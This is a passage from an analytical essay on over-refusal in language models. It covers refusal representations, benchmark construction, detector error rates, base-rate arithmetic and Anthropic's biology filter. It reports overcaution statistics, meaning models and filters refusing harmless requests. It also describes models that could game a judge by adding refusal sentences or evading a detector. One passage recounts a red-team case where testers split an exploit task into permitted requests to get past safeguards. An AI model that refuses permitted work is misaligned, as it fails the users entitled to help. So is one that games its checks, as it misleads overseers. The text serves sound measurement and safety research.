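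When the model refused a harmless request, its activations at the first point were closer to those for other harmless requests, but at the second point they were closer to those for harmful requests it refused. When it answered a harmful request, its activations were closer to those for other harmful requests at the first point and to those for harmless requests it answered at the second. The model therefore seems to represent whether a request is harmful at the first point and whether it will refuse at the second.

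*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible interpretation, that the activations at the second point may also represent harmfulness and the model misjudges some requests by then. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at the first point, and a corresponding difference for refusal at the second. Adding either difference to a harmless request's activations made the model refuse. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness difference changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal difference generally left it at "No".

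A reader commenting on an online post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" answers that question rather than refusing it, so the second difference might promote words like "No" and "Sorry" without any decision to decline. The researchers replied that it does seem to work in this shallow way, prompting refusal words directly. This fits the experiments with stock apologies, in which models learned an opening phrase more readily than a reason to refuse.

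Two later studies also separate harm recognition from refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in a multilingual model, the signal for harm was strongest in the middle layers and the change that accompanied refusal was largest in the late layers. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity between −0.10 and 0.10, where 1 means the same direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. When the model refused, its activations still resembled those for examples of the same task that it answered. Removing the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but had less effect on mistaken refusals, which differed from task to task.

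However, a model's activations don't always distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. Lu and colleagues grouped their fine-tuned models' activations for 250 harmless and 300 harmful XSTest prompts into two clusters. At the best layer, the clusters matched the true labels for less than 76% of the prompts, compared with 55% for labelling every prompt harmful. A classifier trained on labelled activations might do better. Over-refusal probably occurs both when the activations distinguish a harmless request from harmful ones and when they don't, but the proportions are unknown.

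### Over-refusal with a perfect judge

A reward depends on the response, not the reason for it. If every training prompt with the word "kill" is harmful, a model that refuses because of the word gets the same reward as one that refuses because of the user's intention. Even a judge that is never wrong can't tell these models apart on those prompts. They respond differently when someone asks a harmless question containing the word, such as how to kill a Python process.

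A perfect judge can correct the refusal if the Python question is in the training set and the model still answers it occasionally, as the toy model does. But if fine-tuning has raised the refusal rate to 99.9%, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight responses will contain an answer to reward, so the refusal could last through the whole run even if every verdict is right.

A developer who finds a bad refusal can't assume that the judge mislabelled that request. Even if the judge labels the request correctly, its wrong label on a similar training prompt could have caused the refusal.

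## Measuring refusals after training

Training can spread refusals to requests that no judge has scored, so a developer has to test the finished model on new prompts. Most tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that look harmful, because models rarely refuse ordinary ones. Many results so far come from two such tests, XSTest and OR-Bench.

### How the two main tests were built

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, each a single English question. The researchers wrote the prompts by hand and decided themselves which were harmless. The harmless prompts cover ten types, with 25 prompts each, including words with two meanings ("kill a Python process"), figures of speech, video games, definitions and historical events. The researchers made the harmful prompts by changing as few words as possible in the harmless ones, for example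 to "kill a person". They chose prompts by type, without checking whether models refused them. Some prompts are unlikely in real use, such as a request for James Bond's social security number.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write and screen its prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five prompts meant to sound harmful but be harmless. Three other models, GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini-1.5-pro, then classified the rewritten prompts by majority vote. A prompt they flagged as harmful could still be included if another model's answer to it was judged safe. This produced about 80,000 prompts. OR-Bench-Hard is the subset of 1,319 that at least three leading models refused, and a separate set has about 600 harmful prompts.

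In a check on 100 prompts, the three-model vote passed 16% of the harmful ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass could therefore be harmful. Out of 80,000 prompts, that is up to 1,440, more than the whole of OR-Bench-Hard. Selecting prompts that models refused also raises the share of harmful ones, because models refuse those more often. If a fifth of the 1,440 qualified for the hard set, they would make up 22% of it. Some refusals on OR-Bench-Hard may therefore be correct.

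### Current scores

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten public sets of prompts. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, whereas in 2023 Llama 2 with its original instructions fully refused 38% and partly refused another 21.6%. XSTest is now too easy to separate leading models, and as Röttger and colleagues point out, a good score on it doesn't rule out other weaknesses. On *FalseReject*, a newer and harder set, the six models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of prompts.

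On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts, and Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4%. Nobody knows how the model would have responded to the blocked prompts, so its own refusal rate could be anywhere from 6.2% to 23.6%.

Blocks can greatly affect results even on a test unrelated to safety. *GlobeBench* (2026) measures how well models simulate text environments, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave no usable answer to 41% of the items. Across four Claude models, 99.4% of the 3,696 refusals came with a notice that the request had triggered a restriction on cyber content. Testers who read only the response text can miss blocks. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), 266 of 305 blocked responses to one set of medical questions were empty, and the other 39 contained clinical reasoning. Neither kind looks like a refusal, so testers also need to record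 the stop reason.

### Why rates from different benchmarks can't be compared

The same model can get very different scores on different sets of harmless prompts. Lu and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models the same safety fine-tuning and tested both on five benchmarks, using the same list of refusal phrases for each.

| Benchmark | Harmless prompts | Source of the prompts | 1.5B model refused | 7B model refused |
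|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Written by hand | 27% | 34% |
| CoCoNot | 379 | Handwritten examples, expanded by GPT-4 | 12% | 13% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | Written by Mixtral, kept if models refused them | 28% | 66% |
| OKTest | 300 | Written by GPT-4, edited by people | 25% | 13% |
| PHTest | 3,269 | Generated automatically, checked by GPT-4 | 25% | 20% |

The larger model refused more than twice as often as the smaller one on OR-Bench-Hard, but about half as often on OKTest. Because the order of the models changes between benchmarks, no conversion factor could turn one benchmark's refusal rates into another's.

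The choice of prompts within a benchmark matters as much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *FalseReject* that the same models refused an average of 12.1% of prompts in XSTest and 6.2% in the full OR-Bench. The 7B model in the table, however, refused far more of OR-Bench's hard subset than of XSTest. Cui and colleagues caution that the hard subset exaggerates the refusal rates of models whose refusals were used to select its prompts, and they recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Even the full set consists of prompts designed to provoke refusals, so refusal rates on ordinary traffic are usually much lower.

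A benchmark also stops being a fair test once a developer trains on it. Lu and colleagues used the 250 harmless XSTest prompts in their contrastive stage, and the 7B model then answered 93% of them. They therefore treat XSTest as prompts the model has already seen and use the other four benchmarks to measure the effect on new prompts.

### Harmful and harmless prompts together

A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on harmless prompts. In 2023, one Mistral model fully or partly refused only four of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but it fully answered 64% of the harmful ones.

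Models that refuse more harmful prompts generally refuse more harmless ones too. Among the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. The two rates also rose together during Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning. A fall in over-refusal could mean that a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or only that it has become less cautious overall. Its results on harmful prompts help show which.

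Youden's index (the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused) can't replace the two rates. A model that refuses 75% of harmful and 5% of harmless prompts has an index of 0.70, and so does one that refuses 95% and 25%, but few developers would consider the two models interchangeable.

The harmful prompts should also resemble the harmless ones. If the word "kill" appeared only in the harmful prompts, a model that refuses every prompt containing it would score almost perfectly. On matched pairs like those in XSTest, the same model would refuse both "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", so its index on these pairs would be zero.

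### Partial answers and evasions

Many responses are neither full answers nor clear refusals, and researchers count them in different ways. XSTest counts a response that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal, and one that refuses and then answers as a partial refusal. Including partial refusals raises Llama 2's refusal rate from 38% to 59.6%. Jordan counts answering the same question with a different framing as compliance, offering to do a different task as refusal, and asking for clarification as neither.

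*FalseReject* counts a safe partial answer as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts. This raises the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on harmless prompts from 87.5% to 99.7%. Counting partial answers as successes makes sense for ambiguous requests, but it can hide over-refusal.

People find partial refusals hard to recognise. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97.2% of refusals but only 48.6% of partial refusals. Clear definitions may help. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of requests to get round unjust rules, sorts responses into help, deflection and outright refusal. Two reviewers checked 200 labels from its automatic judge, and their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.93. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) distinguishes explicit refusals from responses in which the model fails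 to comply without saying so. For 95 of 100 responses, its automatic judge matched the human label for whether the model had complied.

A simple count of refusals would miss the difference between full and partial answers. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help with dual-use tasks. Testers can report answers, partial answers and refusals separately, then calculate the over-refusal rate twice, once counting partial answers as refusals and once counting them as answers.

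### The refusal detector makes mistakes too

Large tests produce too many responses for people to read, so researchers use automatic detectors to identify refusals. The simplest detectors search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Others use a language model or a trained classifier. WildGuard, described earlier as a harm judge, can also detect refusals.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared WildGuard and phrase matching with three human annotators on responses to all 450 XSTest prompts. WildGuard agreed with the majority of annotators on 89.5% of the responses. On the 401 responses where the annotators were unanimous, WildGuard agreed with them 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. WildGuard also agreed with each annotator more often than phrase matching did.

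By these figures, WildGuard's label matched the majority's on only about 17 of the 49 disputed responses. In the disputed examples that Joad and colleagues print, it labeled responses as refusals when the model asked for clarification, gave partial help or corrected a false premise. In one, the model asked what food a friend likes before recommending a restaurant. A tester who wants to count such replies as answers would get too high a refusal rate from WildGuard.

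Phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals. The phrase list that Campbell and colleagues used matched human judgments on 80% of 200 responses and marked too many as refusals. Röttger and colleagues give an example of such an error, in which GPT-4 told someone whose hamster had died that it was sorry to hear about it and then answered the question. But in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biological risks, phrase matching missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly.

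The next table separates the two kinds of error. It includes a judge trained for the SORRY-Bench safety test, which *A Blind Spot in Alignment* also checked, and the majority vote of three guard models from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026).

| Detector | Responses checked | Refusals found | Answers wrongly marked as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 200 | 56% | 4% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 200 | 93% | 12% |
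| Panel of three guards | 50 | 100% | 17% |

The SORRY-Bench judge has higher overall accuracy than phrase matching, 90.0% to 77.5%, but about half of the responses in that check were refusals. If a model refused only 2% of harmless prompts, then at the error rates in the table, phrase matching would report about 5% and the SORRY-Bench judge about 14%. When refusals are rare, the share of answers that a detector wrongly marks as refusals affects the measured rate far more than the share of refusals that it misses.

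A harm judge detects refusals poorly because good answers and refusals are both harmless. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with phrase matching on XSTest. Llama Guard 3 usually gave the lower over-refusal rate for fine-tuned models.

### Correcting the observed rate

If testers know a detector's two error rates, they can estimate the true refusal rate. The detector marks the refusals it finds plus the answers it gets wrong:

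observed rate = true rate × share of refusals found + (1 − true rate) × share of answers wrongly marked

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − share of answers wrongly marked) ÷ (share of refusals found − share of answers wrongly marked)

Suppose a detector finds 90% of real refusals and wrongly marks 2% of answers as refusals. If it marks 3% of responses to harmless prompts as refusals, the true rate is (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. Of 1,000 responses, the detector marks 30, but only about 10 of these are refusals, and it misses about one other refusal.

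The estimate depends on how accurately the error rates were measured. If the 2% error rate comes from four mistakes on 200 answers, its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. At an error rate of 0.5%, the true refusal rate would be 2.8%, and at 3% or more, the detector's mistakes alone could account for every response it marked as a refusal.

When refusals are this rare, it's easier to read all 30 marked responses. If 10 are refusals, dividing by 0.90 to allow for the missed ones again gives a refusal rate of 1.1%, without needing the share of other answers wrongly marked. Testers still need to know what share of refusals get marked, so they also have to read a random sample of the unmarked responses.

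A refusal detector's error rates on one model may not apply to another, or to the same model after more training. Suppose a detector finds 90% of refusals worded as stock apologies but only half of more tactful ones. If training changes a model's refusals from stock apologies to tactful wording, but the model still refuses 10% of harmless prompts, the measured refusal rate falls from 9% to 5% and the model wrongly appears to have improved.

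### Testing with the judge that gave the reward

If the harm judge that supplied the reward also labels the test requests, the score won't reflect its errors. For example, the judge might label 50 of 1,000 harmless requests as harmful. If the trained model refuses 45 of those 50 and five of the other 950, its over-refusal rate is 5%. A tester who trusts the judge's labels would count the 45 refusals as correct and find only five over-refusals among 950 requests, or about 0.5%.

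The same thing happens with responses. If the judge mistakes harmful help for a safe response when refusal sentences come before it, and the model learns to add those sentences, the same judge will score the trained model's harmful responses as safe. Similarly, if the reward penalises refusals found by a detector, the model could learn to evade questions in ways the detector misses, and measurements with the same detector would show less over-refusal.

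Models that label a benchmark's prompts can affect its scores even if they took no part in training. Cui and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus out of the vote on which OR-Bench prompts were harmless because it was too conservative. It then refused 91% of OR-Bench-Hard. If it had voted, some of those prompts would probably have been labeled harmful and removed, which would have changed every model's score. But voting did not guarantee a low refusal rate. Gemini-1.5-pro voted and still refused 88%.

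Weidener and colleagues used no judge from the maker of any model they tested. When they added an NVIDIA model, they replaced the panel because it included an NVIDIA judge. This removes the most obvious source of shared errors, but even unrelated judges can miss the same requests, as Karne's monitors did, so people still need to check the judges' labels.

### A before-and-after test

The developer should choose the test prompts before training and keep them out of the training data. The test set should include matched harmful and harmless prompts that people have labeled under the written policy. Public benchmarks let the developer compare the model with others, but the developer also needs harmless prompts similar to those the harm judge wrongly flagged, because training is most likely to have caused refusals of such prompts.

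The developer then gives the same prompts to the model from before training and the trained model, with the same settings and no filter. If the developer can't switch the filter off, they should log its blocks separately. Each prompt needs several tries. When Jordan resampled refused prompts from outside the harmful sets four times, every model answered some of them on some tries and refused them on others. The number of these prompts ranged from nine for one model to 144 for another.

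Evaluators have to run the whole set of prompts again after training, because retesting only the prompts that the model refused before would make almost any training look successful. A model that refuses a prompt half the time will answer it on half of the retests even if training changed nothing.

A judge unrelated to the reward then labels the responses, with no indication of which version wrote each one. Jordan used two judges from other makers and counted a refusal in the benchmark screen only when both marked one. One person also labelled a sample weighted towards difficult cases. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of these responses, and their label matched the person's on 81. Seven of the eight mismatches were responses that the judges marked as refusals and the person marked as answers. People should therefore read every response to a harmless prompt that the judges mark as a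 refusal, a sample of the unmarked ones, and a sample of the responses to harmful prompts.

Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the original model refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless prompts and the trained one refuses 45, with one response per prompt. If the two models were given different prompts, the 95% interval for the increase would run from −0.2 to 3.2 percentage points, which includes zero. Now suppose they were given the same prompts, and the trained model refused 25 that the original answered and answered 10 that the original refused. The interval would then run from about 0.3 to 2.7 points, so the increase is probably real.

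This comparison covers only one training run, and chance can change the outcome a great deal, as it did for Lee and colleagues. To learn whether a new judge reduces over-refusal, a developer therefore has to train several models with each judge and compare the averages.

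## From test results to real traffic

How often a model refuses real users depends on what they ask as well as on how the model treats each kind of request. Harmful requests usually make up a far larger share of test and training sets than of real traffic, which can make a judge look much better than it will be in use.

Suppose people send a model a million requests and the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is 0.1%. A request judge flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. The table compares this traffic with a training set of the same size in which half the requests are harmful.

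| | Real traffic | Half-harmful training set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 475,000 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 99.0% |

The judge has the same error rates in both columns. But in real traffic harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a false positive rate of 1% produces more than ten false alarms for every correct flag. If a company used this judge as a live filter, 91% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

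### When the base rate changes the right answer

For a trained model, the base rate often doesn't matter. Anyone who reads a request for a methamphetamine recipe can see what it asks for, and the model should refuse it whether such requests make up half the prompts or one in a million. It should likewise answer the Python question in either case. When the text shows whether a request is harmful, a developer can train on a half-harmful set and use the same labels for ordinary traffic. (The mix can still affect over-refusal, as it did for Mu and colleagues.)

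The base rate does matter when honest and malicious people send the same words. In the earlier example, 1,000 people ask how a piece of malware survives a reboot, and 10 of them plan an attack. Suppose a developer's training set contains 600 copies of this question from a collection of attackers' prompts, labelled harmful, and 400 from ordinary users, labelled harmless. The flag rate is then 0.6, and at β = 0.1 training raises the model's refusal rate on this question from 5% to 28%. If the labels matched the real proportions, the flag rate would be 0.01 and the model would almost never refuse. The developer's choice of where to collect prompts therefore affects how often the model refuses this question.

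Attackers can take advantage of this overlap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce attacks on known software flaws. Anthropic's safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixes, tests of those fixes and small utilities. A programmer repairing a server could have sent many of the same requests. Four of the ten sessions led to a working exploit, and in each of the four a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

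### Converting a score from one mix to another

A judge's score can also depend on the base rate. If a judge is well calibrated on a half-harmful set, 90% of the requests it scores 0.9 there are harmful. To find the share in real traffic, a developer can use Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds:

odds of harm in traffic = odds from the score × (base odds in traffic ÷ base odds in the test set)

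In the test set, where the base odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 1, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In traffic the base odds are 1 to 999, so the same score means odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The next table converts other scores and adds a stream in which 1% of requests are harmful.

| Score on the balanced set | Probability of harm, base rate 0.1% | Probability of harm, base rate 1% |
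|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 91% |

In the first stream, a request with a score of 0.99 has a 9% probability of being harmful, while a request with a score of 0.999 has a 50% probability. Few judges are calibrated well enough to distinguish between these scores.

The conversion assumes that the harmful requests in the test set resemble those in traffic, and likewise for the harmless ones. Sets built to test over-refusal violate this assumption by design. If half of a set consists of questions like "How do I kill a Python process?" and the other half of questions about killing people, the word "kill" doesn't help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In ordinary traffic, most harmless requests don't contain the word, so its presence is some evidence of harm. A score calibrated on such a set would therefore convert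 to too low a probability of harm for requests in traffic that contain "kill".

A converted probability of 0.9% means that about nine of every 1,000 requests with that score are harmful. What the developer should do next depends on whether careful readers could identify those nine from their text. If they could, the developer should correct the labels. If all 1,000 requests are the same question from different people, readers can't separate them, and the developer has to choose one response for everyone.

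### Setting a refusal threshold from costs

That choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let M be the cost of answering a malicious request, R the cost of refusing an honest one, and p the probability that the request is malicious. Answering has an expected cost of p × M, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Refusing is cheaper when

p > R ÷ (R + M)

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing needlessly, the threshold is 1%. The table shows the threshold for several values of this ratio, and the corresponding score on a balanced set when 0.1% of traffic is harmful.

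| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a needless refusal | Refuse above this probability in traffic | Equivalent score on the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.09 |

A developer who trains on a balanced set and uses the usual threshold of 0.5 therefore treats a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. That ratio may be far too low for help with a biological weapon and is far too high for a rude limerick, so any single threshold will be wrong for some kinds of harm.

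M should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. If the same information is on the first page of a web search, refusing prevents little harm, however terrible the possible use. R depends on what the user gets instead of a full answer. If a partial answer prevents as much harm as a refusal but the honest user loses only a tenth as much, the ratio of M to R becomes ten times larger, and the developer can justify holding back the full answer much more often.

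For training, the developer converts each ambiguous request's score to a probability of harm, then labels the request "refuse" if the probability is above the threshold and "answer" if it is below. The malware question, with a 1% probability of harm, would be labeled "answer" if the developer treats answering a harmful request as 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and "refuse" if 500 times as bad. Copying the real mix of traffic into the training set would be a poor alternative, because a set of 10,000 prompts would then contain only about ten harmful ones.

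### What a refusal costs the user

Developers usually have to guess at R, but Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated one part of it, the chance that a user stops the conversation after a refusal. Kireyev used two public collections of chatbot conversations to compare refused and answered users whose prompts were alike. The prompts had to be alike because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the response. The comparison was possible because a model picks its words partly at random, so it sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts.

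In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for prompt content changed the estimate substantially for some models. For Koala-13b, an early open model, it reduced the raw gap from 21 points to 3.

The effect of a refusal also depended on who was asking. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. Users who continue after a refusal are not necessarily satisfied. Among GPT-3.5-turbo users in the risky sample, 78% of non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

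These figures cover refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of over-refusal, and a company loses little when a user who wanted help with a crime leaves. Kireyev also measured only whether the user sent one more message, and warns that both collections attracted enthusiasts and testers. A company can run the same analysis on its own logs for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

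### Combining refusal rates

To estimate how often a trained model will refuse harmless requests in traffic, a developer measures its refusal rate on each kind of request and weights the rates by their shares of traffic. Suppose that borderline requests make up 0.5% of harmless traffic and the model refuses 20% of them, while it refuses 0.05% of everything else:

0.005 × 20% + 0.995 × 0.05% = 0.10% + 0.05% = 0.15%

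The model refuses about 1,500 of every million harmless requests, and two thirds of those it refuses are borderline. On a benchmark made up only of borderline prompts, it would refuse 20%, more than 130 times its rate across all harmless requests.

Both inputs are hard to measure. If borderline requests make up 2% of traffic rather than 0.5%, the overall rate triples to 0.45% with no change in the model. To estimate that share, people have to classify a random sample of traffic. Measuring the 0.05% refusal rate on ordinary requests requires a large test. In 10,000 ordinary requests, a developer would expect five refusals, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.12%.

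An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most. If 40% of a virologist's requests are borderline, the same model refuses 8% of all the virologist's requests, more than 50 times the overall rate. A separate safeguard in Claude Fable 5 silently weakened replies on topics such as the design of machine-learning chips. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted by the blogger Willison, 2026). If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have affected 30% of their requests. Anthropic backed away from the policy after an outcry from researchers.

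### What the published figures count

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 gives some of the most useful figures for 2026 models. Anthropic tested its models on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran each model first with no instructions and then with the standing instructions it uses on claude.ai, its consumer service. The production filters were off in both cases. The table converts Anthropic's safety scores into failure rates.

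| Model | Over-refusal: no instructions | Over-refusal: claude.ai | Harmful help: no instructions | Harmful help: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.1% | 0.5% |

The claude.ai instructions made every model refuse harmless prompts slightly more often and give harmful help much less often. For Fable 5.1, harmful help fell by almost 5 percentage points, while over-refusal rose by 0.34 points. Whether this trade is worthwhile in real traffic depends on how many requests of each kind there are. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 50,000 harmless ones as sensitive as the test prompts. The instructions would then prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause about 170 needless refusals, which is still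 worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than three and a half times as bad as a needless refusal. Anthropic also grades strictly, and counted as harmful many responses that discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail.

Figures from live services often use different units from test results. According to Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model's filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a filter, about 5% of sessions would be affected. If the filters instead acted on every request in the affected sessions, the rate per request would also be about 5%. The same session rate can therefore correspond to request rates that differ by a factor of 20.

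Nor does 5% measure how many requests are harmful, since it includes false alarms and leaves out harmful requests that the filters missed. In the million-request example, the judge flags 1.09% of traffic, eleven times the true share of harmful requests. A developer could try to correct for this:

base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

With exact error rates, the formula gives the right answer, 0.1%. But if the developer measures the false positive rate as 0.9% when it is really 1%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%, and if the developer measures it as 1.1%, the estimate falls below zero. Harmful requests are so rare here that an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate is as large as their true share of traffic.

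Reading a sample of the flagged requests works better. If people check 500 of the 10,940 flagged requests and find 43 harmful ones, the judge has flagged about 940 harmful requests in total. Allowing for the 5% of harmful requests that it misses gives a base rate of about 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.07% to 0.13%. This estimate assumes that the judge catches 95% of harmful requests in real traffic, which may be too high if the harmful requests in the test set were mostly obvious. Reading a request also can't reveal its purpose when the text is ambiguous. For those requests, a company needs other evidence, such as what the account did before and afterwards.

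### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

A small average can hide a very high rate on one subject, as it did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic told the user about the switch, which it calls a fallback. Anthropic set the biology and chemistry classifier to catch most requests on those subjects, whether or not they were dangerous.

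These blocks came from a filter running alongside the model, not from refusals the model had learned in training, so retraining Fable with a better harm judge would not have affected them. In a later Anthropic test, which didn't use the questions people had complained about, Fable 5 without its filters refused only 0.01% of harmless sensitive prompts.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (June 2026), a small test with no named author, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to give the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark.

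| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, including those on virology. With only 15 questions per subject, chance could explain why the filter blocked more high-school biology questions than virology questions, but the filter was clearly not separating coursework from dangerous research.

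The overall figure of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. In the four life-science and chemistry subjects, the filter blocked 72% of the questions. If such questions made up 3% of someone's requests, and the filter blocked nothing else, it would block about 2% of their requests. A biology student would ask such questions far more often and have a much larger share of requests blocked, so Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions and the student's complaint can both be accurate.

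Other testers got different rates because they asked different questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The filter blocked no computer security questions in the small academic test, perhaps because those questions tested knowledge and the filter reacts to practical tasks.

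Users complained throughout the summer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the blocking as a running joke and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions.

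Anthropic defended the broad filter on the grounds that a miss could be catastrophic, while an honest user would still get an answer from a capable model. In its tests, Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and sophisticated attackers know how to make such work look like ordinary research. When M is very large and R is small, the refusal threshold is close to zero, and blocking nearly all biology can be the right choice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology.

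The weakest part of this argument is the claim that R is small. In the test through Claude Code, a blocked question produced an error instead of a fallback, and one such error can halt a larger job involving several agents. For those users, a false positive was much worse than a slightly weaker answer. The argument for a large M is harder for outsiders to check, because it rests on Anthropic's assessment of how much Fable would add to what an attacker could already do.

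On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new version of the filter that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing across its products. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology then usually got through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still caused a fallback, by then to Claude Opus 5, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology.

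An 85% fall in fallbacks can differ from the fall in the false positive rate, because some fallbacks are correct. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks and ten of those requests were harmful. If the new filter causes 150 and still catches all ten, false positives fall from 990 to 140, or by 86%, and the share of fallbacks that are correct rises from 1% to about 7%. But fallbacks could also fall by 85% if the new filter missed five of the ten. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate. Part of the improvement also came from a change in the rules. At launch, Anthropic had chosen to block a wide margin of requests that were very likely harmless, so many of the old fallbacks were intended.

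The safety margin can widen again when a model becomes more capable. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. But Anthropic kept a wider margin for cybersecurity than it would otherwise have chosen, because the new model was better at attacks. Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to intervene than those of Opus 5.

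### How vetted access changes the base rate

A company can also change the base rate by checking who its users are. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two verification programmes, one for life scientists and one for security teams.

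Suppose a million people want to ask the same toxicology question and 1,000 of them are malicious. A verification programme admits 90% of the honest people and 1% of the malicious ones.

| Group | Honest | Malicious | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
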